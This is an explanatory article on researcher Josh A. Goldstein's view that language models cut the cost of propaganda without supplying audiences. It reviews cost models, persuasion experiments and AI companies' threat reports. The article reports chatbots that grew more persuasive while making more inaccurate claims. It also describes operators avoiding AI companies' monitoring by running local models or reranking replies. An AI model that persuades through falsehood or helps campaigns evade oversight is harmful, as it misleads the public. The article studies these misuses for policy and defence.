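# Josh A. Goldstein on whether fears of AI disinformation are overstated

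## Goldstein's position and the terms it uses

Josh A. Goldstein studies covert online propaganda and how new technology is misused to produce it. He is a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Much of his recent work concerns language models, AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and write new text on instruction, and how useful they are to the governments, parties and hired firms that run propaganda campaigns. He holds that language models make propaganda cheaper and easier to produce in bulk, but that propaganda achieves little without an audience, whether a person or a model wrote it. He therefore disagrees both with people who expect AI disinformation to swing elections and with people who dismiss it.

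Goldstein took a first degree in government at Harvard and then a master's degree and a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, where his 2021 thesis bore the title *Foreign Influence Operations in the Cyber Age*. He was a predoctoral and then a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that investigated the abuse of social media, from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford University's *Josh A. Goldstein*. He then moved to CSET, and CSET's *Josh A. Goldstein*, his staff profile, still gave his post as research fellow on the CyberAI Project in August 2026. (Brett J. Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, who writes on the same subject and is more alarmed, is a different person.)

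Goldstein wrote much of this work with others, often Renée DiResta, formerly research manager at the Observatory and now at Georgetown's McCourt School. In a later paper, which the two discuss in the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, they argue that well-resourced states now combine open and covert propaganda in one campaign, running broadcasters, diplomats' accounts and state news sites alongside networks of fake personas.

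### Influence operations, propaganda and disinformation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message may be true or false, and the operator may be a foreign state, a domestic politician or a marketing firm. Propaganda is information that an actor designs to shape perceptions in its own interest. It can be open, as when a state broadcaster presents its government's position under its own name. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately. Many, but not all, influence operations use it.

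A tweet that Goldstein and his co-authors reproduce shows why the distinction matters. It comes from a campaign in Ghana backed by Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organisation that posed as American activists on social media around the 2016 US election. The tweet linked to a video of police repeatedly tasing a Black man who was holding his baby in his Phoenix apartment, and the writer added that "we" are not safe in this country. It was the campaign's most retweeted post. If the video was genuine and the description accurate, the only false part of the tweet would be the word "we", which implied that the writer was American. The tweet would still be propaganda, because a Russian organisation was promoting it for its own ends, and part of an influence operation, because the writer was posing as an American.

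A more truthful AI system would not solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a model that kept closely to the facts might be more useful to a skilled propagandist than one that often produced falsehoods. Also, not every operation aims to persuade. Some aim to stir up people who already agree, and others only to distract, by filling a feed with other material until users no longer see an awkward story. The quality of any single post matters much less when the goal is distraction.

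### The 2023 report and its seven predictions

The January 2023 report is the fullest statement of the position. Goldstein wrote it with Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova. DiResta recalled on a Lawfare podcast that her group at Stanford had research access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and began to write papers on the risks; Goldstein led the one with OpenAI. In October 2021 the partners held a two-day workshop with 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy, and more than a year of further work followed.

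Two of the authors, Sastry and Gentzel, listed OpenAI as their affiliation, Gentzel as a contractor. The authors disclosed that some of them worked for AI developers and that their backgrounds might bias their perspective. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a developer gains when people think its product is powerful and loses when they think it is dangerous. The authors wrote that the most reliable way to keep large language models out of influence operations is not to build them, but they set that option aside as extremely unlikely and turned to ways of building them differently. They were right about the likelihood, but a developer's staff had an interest in reaching that judgment. But they also warned that tighter rules on releasing models could concentrate the technology in a few companies, a warning that hardly favours OpenAI.

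Goldstein and his co-authors organised their seven predictions using a 2019 framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates a campaign's actors, behaviours and content. Actors are the people really behind the campaign. Behaviours are their techniques, such as automated posting or paying "click farms" (workers who click on posts to make them look popular). Content is what the accounts post. Investigators look at all three because a campaign can be honest in one respect and deceptive in another. For example, real activists may use fake accounts to inflate their numbers, and foreign agents may circulate a true story. The right-hand column below sorts the predictions by the kind of change each would bring.

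| Prediction | Heading | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, and more varied ones, as the price of text falls | Actors | Cheaper or larger |
| A bigger role for propaganda-for-hire firms | Actors | Cheaper or larger |
| Campaigns on a larger scale | Behaviour | Cheaper or larger |
| Existing tactics at lower cost, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others | Behaviour | Cheaper or larger |
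| New tactics: personalised text in real time, one-to-one chatbots | Behaviour | New tactic |
| More credible and persuasive messages | Content | Better content |
| Propaganda that is harder to discover | Content | Better content |

Four of the seven concern price and volume. The authors already had small demonstrations. In 2019 a Harvard medical student used GPT-2, a weaker forerunner of GPT-3, to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them as if ordinary citizens had written them. Volunteers could not tell them from human comments. In 2022 a researcher adapted a freely available model to imitate the message board 4chan and posted more than 30,000 machine-written messages on it in three days. The authors reasoned that if one person could do this, a political group with little money could too. Hired firms also mattered because a marketing agency has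 ordinary business uses for an AI account, so an AI company that screens its customers will probably accept it.

The two predictions about content start from the mistakes that used to give operations away. Automated accounts repeated the same wording, which platforms learned to spot. Longer articles were harder to fake. Russian military intelligence ran a news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists, and the operation was exposed after an editor elsewhere noticed that these personas had plagiarised one another. Propagandists linked to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelance writers instead, some of whom looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model can produce new wording every time, in fluent local idiom, and using one avoids the risk that a hired writer will investigate the client.

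The new tactics the authors had in mind were articles rewritten for each combination of reader characteristics and chatbots that argue with a target over a long exchange. They cited research in which talking to a much simpler chatbot changed people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They left open whether personalised text would be worth the effort, since that depends on how much more persuasive it is than one good article for everybody.

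The distinction between a cheaper practice and a new one is less firm than it looks in the table, because when costs fall far enough, tactics appear that nobody would have paid for before. Internet Research Agency accounts were already sending direct messages to individual Americans, but no troll farm could afford a patient personal conversation with each of a hundred thousand people.

This is one reason to distrust "cheaper, not transformed" as a summary of Goldstein's view. It fits four of the predictions and leaves out the other three. It also conflicts with the executive summary, where he and his co-authors conclude that language models "could significantly affect how influence operations are waged". Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues went further in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a shorter version for Stanford's website, writing that the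 models "will likely transform online influence operations". OpenAI published the same judgment on its own site.

They also wanted to "avoid threat inflation or a sole focus on doomsday scenarios", and described many of the developments as possible rather than inevitable. They had high confidence only that propagandists would find language models useful, and said the exact use was unclear. None of this is a forecast that AI propaganda will change many minds. "Transform" refers to how people run campaigns, and a campaign's methods can change completely while its audience stays small.

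### The argument in four premises

Put together from the 2023 report and Goldstein's later statements, most of them joint, the position runs as follows.

1. Language models cut the cost of producing propaganda. The 2023 authors gave a simple formula for when a person checking machine drafts is cheaper than a person writing, and the experiment that Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, describe suggests that the saving costs little in persuasiveness.
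2. Cheap content does not bring an audience. The 2023 authors compared influence operations with marketing: success depends on resources and on getting the material in front of the target. Goldstein and DiResta repeated the point in MIT Technology Review in June 2024.
3. The use of AI in a campaign is therefore no proof that the campaign had an impact.
4. Both hype and neglect do harm. Exaggerated warnings teach people to distrust everything they read, which is often what the propagandist wants, while neglect gives operators time to build a following.

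The third premise follows from the first two. If AI saves money on writing, a propagandist will use it whether or not anybody reads the result, so an investigator who finds AI-written posts has learned something about the operator's costs but nothing yet about readers. However, a lack of proof of impact does not mean there was no impact. Clicks and shares are a poor measure of influence, as the 2023 authors acknowledged, and the effects of distraction or lost trust may leave few traces in them.

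The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the 2023 report itself contains the best reason to doubt it. Goldstein and colleagues listed three things that hold existing campaigns back: limited resources, poor or unsuitable messages, and early discovery. Language models clearly help with the messages. They also help with resources, but only for writing, since a model does not by itself supply followers or press coverage. Platforms delete the fake accounts they discover, and an account that lasts two years has far more chance to gather real followers than one that lasts two weeks. So if language models make campaigns harder to discover, as predicted, cheap content could still bring an audience, though slowly. Goldstein and colleagues recognized this, writing that language models might partly overcome the existing limits and could then pose a significant problem.

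The fourth premise concerns how the public reacts, and it would need its own evidence even if the other three were beyond dispute. In 2023 the authors applied it to media education. They wrote that if teachers stress that any account might be an AI-powered bot, people may use the idea to dismiss arguments they already dislike. They also wrote that the lack of a single remedy that works was "not an excuse for defeatism".

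### The change of emphasis after 2023

The doubt about audiences predates the 2023 report. In December 2021, Goldstein and DiResta published *China's Fake Twitter Accounts Are Tweeting Into the Void* in Foreign Policy. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Goldstein also hosted a panel on automated propaganda, with Sastry among the speakers. CSET's question for the panel was whether the threat was "more bark than bite".

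His most alarmed writing came a few months after that release, in *The Coming Age of AI-Powered Propaganda*, an April 2023 Foreign Affairs essay written with Sastry. They wrote that models seemed about to give users a "near limitless supply of original text with limited human effort". They described dangers to both people's beliefs and their trust in the information they rely on, and wrote that risks that had looked theoretical a few years earlier looked increasingly realistic.

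The spread of ChatGPT largely explains the difference in tone between January and April. In the January report, the authors said they could not foresee when a free, easy-to-use tool for producing first-rate text would reach the public. They wrote that no such tool existed for use at scale in 2022. By April, more than 100 million people had used ChatGPT, and propagandists without technical skills no longer faced one of their main obstacles.

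On 30 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel whose operators had used its tools, mostly to write and translate posts and comments. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* described the campaigns as simple and ineffective. But Goldstein told the outlet that "we should not over-index" on the announcement, because nobody knew what other operators would do with AI or which operations were still undiscovered. His essay with DiResta appeared nine days after the announcement. It called for people to "rightsize" the threat in an election year, a line that CSET highlighted in its notice of the piece.

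Those two statements are warnings against opposite mistakes, and neither retracts anything from 2023. In 2023 Goldstein and his co-authors asked what propagandists could do with language models, whereas in 2024 he asked what known propagandists had achieved with them. The second question is still open for at least one of those co-authors. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an article for Lawfare, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but still doubts whether the campaigns shift public opinion.

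## How language models change the cost and quality of propaganda

A language model saves a propagandist money only if checking its drafts takes less paid time than writing the posts by hand. In the 2023 report, Goldstein and colleagues turned that comparison into a formula with five quantities:

- w, the hourly wage
- L_h, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- L_r, the number of machine drafts a person can review in an hour
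- p, the share of drafts that are good enough to post
- c, the cost of having the model produce one draft

Writing n posts by hand takes n/L_h hours and costs n × w/L_h. With a model, the campaign needs n/p drafts to end up with n usable posts, because reviewers throw the rest away. Each draft costs w/L_r in reviewing time plus c for the model, which comes to (n/p) × (w/L_r + c). If c is small enough to ignore, n and w cancel out of the comparison, and the model is cheaper whenever

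L_r / L_h > 1/p

Reviewing drafts until a good one turns up must take a person less time than writing a post.

Suppose a campaign needs 10,000 posts and pays its staff $10 an hour. They can write 10 posts an hour or review 100 model-written drafts an hour, and half the drafts are usable. Writing the posts by hand takes 1,000 hours and costs $10,000. With a model, the staff review 20,000 drafts in 200 hours, which costs $2,000. Reviewing is 10 times as fast as writing, and the staff review only two drafts for each usable post. The campaign would still break even if one draft in ten were usable. The wage doesn't affect whether switching to the model saves money, but a campaign that pays lower wages saves fewer dollars.

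### How much a campaign could save

Micah Musser, who co-wrote the 2023 report, put real figures into a version of this formula in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The wage and output figures came from press reports about Russian troll farms, which suggested pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and 5 to 25 posts an hour. On those figures, a human-written post costs 44 cents on average. A 40-token post (a token is a word or part of one) from GPT-4 cost about a quarter of a cent at 2023 prices, so ignoring c is reasonable. Including it would have added about $48 in the example above.

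Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists review text than write it, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 times from studies of programmers who used AI tools. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of all the uncertain figures. On average, using a model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%), and a highly reliable model cut writing costs by up to 70%. Over a campaign of 10 million tweets, a model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million, though this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A campaign of that size is realistic, since Musser estimated from data Twitter released that operators linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

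Musser found that an AI company would have to detect misuse in somewhere between 1% and 10% of its model's outputs to cancel out a propagandist's savings and make them go back to human writers. However, a propagandist who can download a free model that works 90% as well will switch to it. In that case, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign.

These savings apply only to text. Musser warned that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. One of his sources put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, with half earmarked for cash payments, probably wages. Even if every employee had been a writer, a 70% saving on wages would have cut the budget by only about 35%. Musser also doubted that propagandists always choose the cheapest method, since a government office that gains status from a large staff has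 little reason to replace its workers.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Cheap text is of little use to propagandists if it persuades nobody. In December 2021, Goldstein tested whether GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda, working with Jason Chao, Shelby Grossman, Alex Stamos and Michael Tomz, all then at Stanford. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three versions per topic, 18 in all, and the team rejected drafts only for being too long or too short.

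The researchers then summed up each original article as a one-sentence claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each of 8,221 US adults rated four of these claims without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. The table gives the share who Goldstein and colleagues reported agreed or strongly agreed.

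| What participants read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 fell 3.9 points short of the human propagandists. The difference was no longer statistically significant after people either discarded the two articles that missed the intended point or edited the prompts. The other 16 of the 18 articles made the point, which gives a rough value of 89% for p, the share of output that is usable. At that rate, using the model saves money if a reviewer reads even slightly faster than a writer writes. Musser used the same figure but noted that making the right point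 is a low bar for "usable".

The 52.7% figure warrants more caution because the researchers chose the "best" article on each topic by how many participants agreed after reading it. A propagandist could make the same choice only by testing drafts on readers, which would cost money that the formula leaves out. The figure also compares the best of three machine-written articles with a single human-written one.

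The experiment cannot show that human or machine propaganda works in the world. Every participant had to read the article, whereas most people who come across one online scroll past it. Participants also answered immediately, so nobody knows how many still agreed a week later. The comparison between the human and machine articles is more reliable, because both had the same artificial advantages. It could still have been biased, since GPT-3 was given the claim that the researchers tested readers on. As a check, they also asked whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals, which only 38.7% of readers found trustworthy.

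### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

A Russian-backed website called DC Weekly later provided a test outside the laboratory. It posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and planted false stories about Ukraine among ordinary news. Members of the US Congress repeated one of these stories, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT. On 20 September, it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a chosen slant. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

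Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had slowed just before the change and a comparison with those weeks would have exaggerated the effect. The range of topics also widened. The average score for how widely an article's content spreads across 28 topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This score describes the mixture within each article, so it is only indirect evidence about the whole site, but the site was also drawing on a wider set of sources by then. Coverage of guns and crime increased too, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

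To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With ten articles from each period, the researchers could have missed a small loss of quality, but probably not a large one.

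The researchers could not rule out that something else changed at DC Weekly in the same month, such as its staff or budget. The case also fits the cost formula badly, because copying other people's articles was already almost free. For that low price, the site now got text that no search engine would match to a source, in whatever tone its operators chose. A calculation of wages saved would not include this improvement in quality.

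The operators also seem to have skipped most of the reviewing. Some articles went online with the model's own notes, including one saying that the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Publishing unread drafts costs less than the formula assumes, but the notes helped the researchers establish that the site was using AI and when it had started.

### Do chatbots make propaganda more than cheaper?

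Propagandists were already writing tweets and articles by hand. A chatbot that debates politics with one person at a time is harder to describe as a cheaper version of something they already made, and several large experiments since 2025 have found that such conversations change opinions. If the view that language models mainly make propaganda cheaper is wrong, it is most likely wrong about these chatbots.

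The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead. On a 100-point scale of agreement, a message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.6. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

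*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or customised messages over a generic one. The British study is far larger and covers many more issues, so its result on conversation deserves more weight.

Campaigners already have other ways of persuading people, and the comparison with those changed quickly. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, set two versions of Anthropic's Claude against videos making the same case, including real campaign advertisements. They found no advantage for the chatbots. Then Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two more experiments with 19,145 participants and newer models. In the first, from August 2025, chatbots raised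 support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. (These figures count people who come to support a policy, so they are not comparable with the British points on a scale.)

The researchers attribute the change to better models, which may explain most of it. But they had also changed the instructions, and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words per conversation, up from fewer than 300. In their second experiment, in November 2025, the effect ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

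Voters' preferences between real candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with each chatbot arguing for one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than studies usually find for video advertisements. However, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, preferences among more than 2,300 Americans moved by only about two to four points, and people seldom changed whom they planned to vote for. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, where fewer people presumably had firm views.

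Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. In the 2025 American study, more than half remained after five weeks on an index of three immigration questions, but the effect of the human video faded at the same rate. The 2026 experiments measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the newer models' lead over advertising lasts.

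Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg's team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups almost 30% were inaccurate. The models were most persuasive when they made a large number of checkable claims, and the more claims they made, the more of them were wrong. Falsehood itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. Instructions to use facts and evidence had mixed effects in the 2026 experiments, making Claude more persuasive and GPT-5 much less so.

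For a propagandist, the British result on a small model matters more than the records set by the biggest ones. The researchers took a model that could run on a laptop and added a second model that picked, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the user's mind. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use such techniques to get around AI companies' safeguards. However, they trained their second model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's service, so an operator who wanted to avoid an AI company's monitoring would have to build that part from a freely available model too.

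These findings refute the claim that AI's only effect on propaganda is to make it cheaper. They support the 2023 report on conversation, since it listed one-to-one chatbots among its new tactics. They give less support to the other new tactic it described, text tailored to the individual. In the British study, giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

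None of these experiments tested a covert campaign. The researchers recruited participants, who in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That knowledge may matter less than expected. In the 2025 American study, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI. The larger difficulty for a covert campaign is getting people to talk to a chatbot at all. British participants spent nine minutes on average in conversation, far longer than people spend reading a tweet.

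Chen and colleagues estimated this cost by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Each conversation cost them $3.68, including five cents for the model. From this and two other ways of recruiting people, they estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. That apparent saving depends on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, while advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. With the median expert's figure of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

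An operator could avoid the cost of recruiting users by tampering with a chatbot that people already use. Goldstein and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated in 2016. Chen and colleagues now describe a similar danger, that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems people trust for political information and voting advice.

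## Why reaching an audience remains difficult

Propagandists had trouble finding readers well before they had language models. On 2 December 2021, Twitter announced that it had removed two networks promoting the Chinese government's version of events in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority. One network had 2,048 accounts and the other had 112. Twitter attributed the smaller one to Changyu Culture, a private company working for the regional government. In *One Topic, Two Networks*, DiResta, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) described how the accounts amplified state media and circulated videos of Uyghurs talking about their lives. The operators had plenty of material, but the accounts got very little engagement, as Goldstein and DiResta reported in their Foreign Policy article, *China's Fake Twitter Accounts Are Tweeting Into the Void*.

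DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, gives fuller figures for six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections, three of which Twitter connected to China and three to Iran. They posted 705,864 tweets. Of these, 592,333, or 84%, received no likes, though the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. Twitter released the data a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the figures are a rough baseline for what propagandists achieved without it. AI-generated text could help them if the occasional tweet spreads widely partly by luck, because an operator who posts ten times as many tweets gets more chances. But the extra tweets go to the same few followers unless the operator also adds accounts, and a larger volume of posts is easier for a platform to notice.

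### Why better text does not bring readers

According to Goldstein and colleagues, an AI-assisted operation needs four things: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and a receptive audience. The operation fails if any one of these is missing. ChatGPT gave almost everyone access to a capable model, but it didn't give them a way to distribute the output.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation from the past year that comes close to a controlled test. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-seen, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that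 follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, and the accounts may have differed in other ways, but small differences in wording can hardly explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one. Even if each tweet had been as persuasive as GPT-3's full articles were in Goldstein's experiment, where the effect was about 19 percentage points, the least-seen tweet would have persuaded about 11 people.

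In *Propagandists are using AI too*, published in MIT Technology Review, Goldstein and DiResta (2024) argued that producing content is only the first step, because even the most convincing post still needs an algorithm to promote it or an influencer to share it. The accounts that drive public conversation mostly belong to real people with large followings, who pass on material they like. China and other well-resourced states therefore secretly hire such people. Goldstein and DiResta judged that "influential real accounts have far more potential for impact than AI-powered fakes". Goldstein had applied the same reasoning in February 2024 to news websites that nobody visits.

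States can also use audiences they already have, which makes DiResta and Goldstein's Security Studies article on "full-spectrum" propaganda relevant to AI. A government with a popular broadcaster can immediately show its viewers machine-written text, and use covert accounts to make the message look independent. Rybar works in a similar way, though it is not a state broadcaster. Its main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one ChatGPT user wrote for both Rybar's own accounts and accounts with no declared connection to it.

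### What AI companies have found

In its first threat report, published in May 2024, OpenAI rated the five networks it had disrupted on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution before he joined OpenAI. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and attracts no outside interest. A Category 3 operation has reached several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have carried the operation's material, and in Category 5, public figures have taken it up. A Category 6 operation leads to a policy response or a call for violence. None of the five networks scored above 2. The table compares them with seven operations that OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

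| Disclosed | Operation | Category | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five networks from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower | Little authentic engagement |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", pro-Russian articles for African readers | Low 4 | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites |
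| February 2026 | "Fish Food", the Rybar network | High 3 | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers; no pickup by mainstream news |
| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese criticism of US technology policy | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, a supposed expert body promoted from Russia | Low 3 | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
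| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", fake journalists run from Iran | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", a fake think tank in Latin America run from Russia | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response |

The ratings measure where material spread and are only a loose guide to how many people saw it. "Trolling Stone" ranks above the Rybar network because a few Argentine news sites ran its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten engagements. Every operation in Category 4 or 5 got there through news coverage, not by building a large following for fake accounts.

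Reports from 2025 reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, covered ten cases, including several covert influence operations. Nimmo told NPR at the time that better tools did not necessarily bring those operations better results. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described propagandists using its Gemini model for research, translation, drafting and advice on how to widen their reach. Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of this use. Google found that the model made the propagandists more productive but gave them no new capabilities.

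### Operations that reached the press

Dark Clark is the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Russian operators promoted a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did much of the research. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how one of the group's stories spread from Peru to Poland. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then picked up the story, and a far-right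 Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

Little of this depended on machine-written text. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. Some of the fakes still caused trouble. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a false recording the group released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee warned that the government would cut off La Paz's supply. The government had to deny the claim. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's judgment that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

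The Iranian operation fits less well with the view that better text does not bring an audience. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 pieces, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. NPR reports that one outlet, the Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that this would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years earlier.

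Better grammar gains an account few followers, but good writing can directly secure distribution through an editor, who chooses articles largely by reading them. "No Bell" had used this method in Africa. Its articles appeared on news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 pieces with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

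Publication did not guarantee readers, though. Antoniuk reports that one outlet that carried the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Not every placement involved an editor, since one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without prior review.

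### What the threat reports miss

Goldstein's 2024 warning against giving too much weight to OpenAI's first report applies to the later ones too. An AI company sees only what people do on its own service, and it can publish only what it catches. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an example of how much that leaves out. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other documents the user uploaded described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

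TechLetters, a newsletter on technology and security, argues in *AI propaganda factories* that serious operators will prefer such local models because a company can cut off access to its own. If so, threat reports over-represent careless or less capable groups. But they could also over-represent successful operations, since one that reaches newspapers is more likely to attract investigators. The campaign against Takaichi suggests that operating where OpenAI can't see does not guarantee success. Of its videos that investigators found on YouTube, the most popular had four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. But the user's own report indicated that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so investigators probably saw only part of it.

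Some propaganda work does not need an audience. The same Chinese user described efforts to silence individual critics by insulting them, publishing fake news of their deaths and filing false complaints about their accounts. X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. Judged by views or shares, such a campaign would look like a failure even if it drove its target off the platform. The argument about distribution therefore applies much less to harassment than to attempts to sway the public.

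No one has measured whether the Bandera story changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine, so Dark Clark's high rating shows reach and a political reaction, but not persuasion. The operators' own claims aren't reliable evidence either, because OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors.

The companies have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one Chinese campaign that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and another linked to false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI builds data centres and was a target of the second campaign. It still reported that neither campaign seemed to have gained much authentic engagement. That is some reason to trust its account, because a more alarming finding would have made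 opposition to data centres look more foreign.

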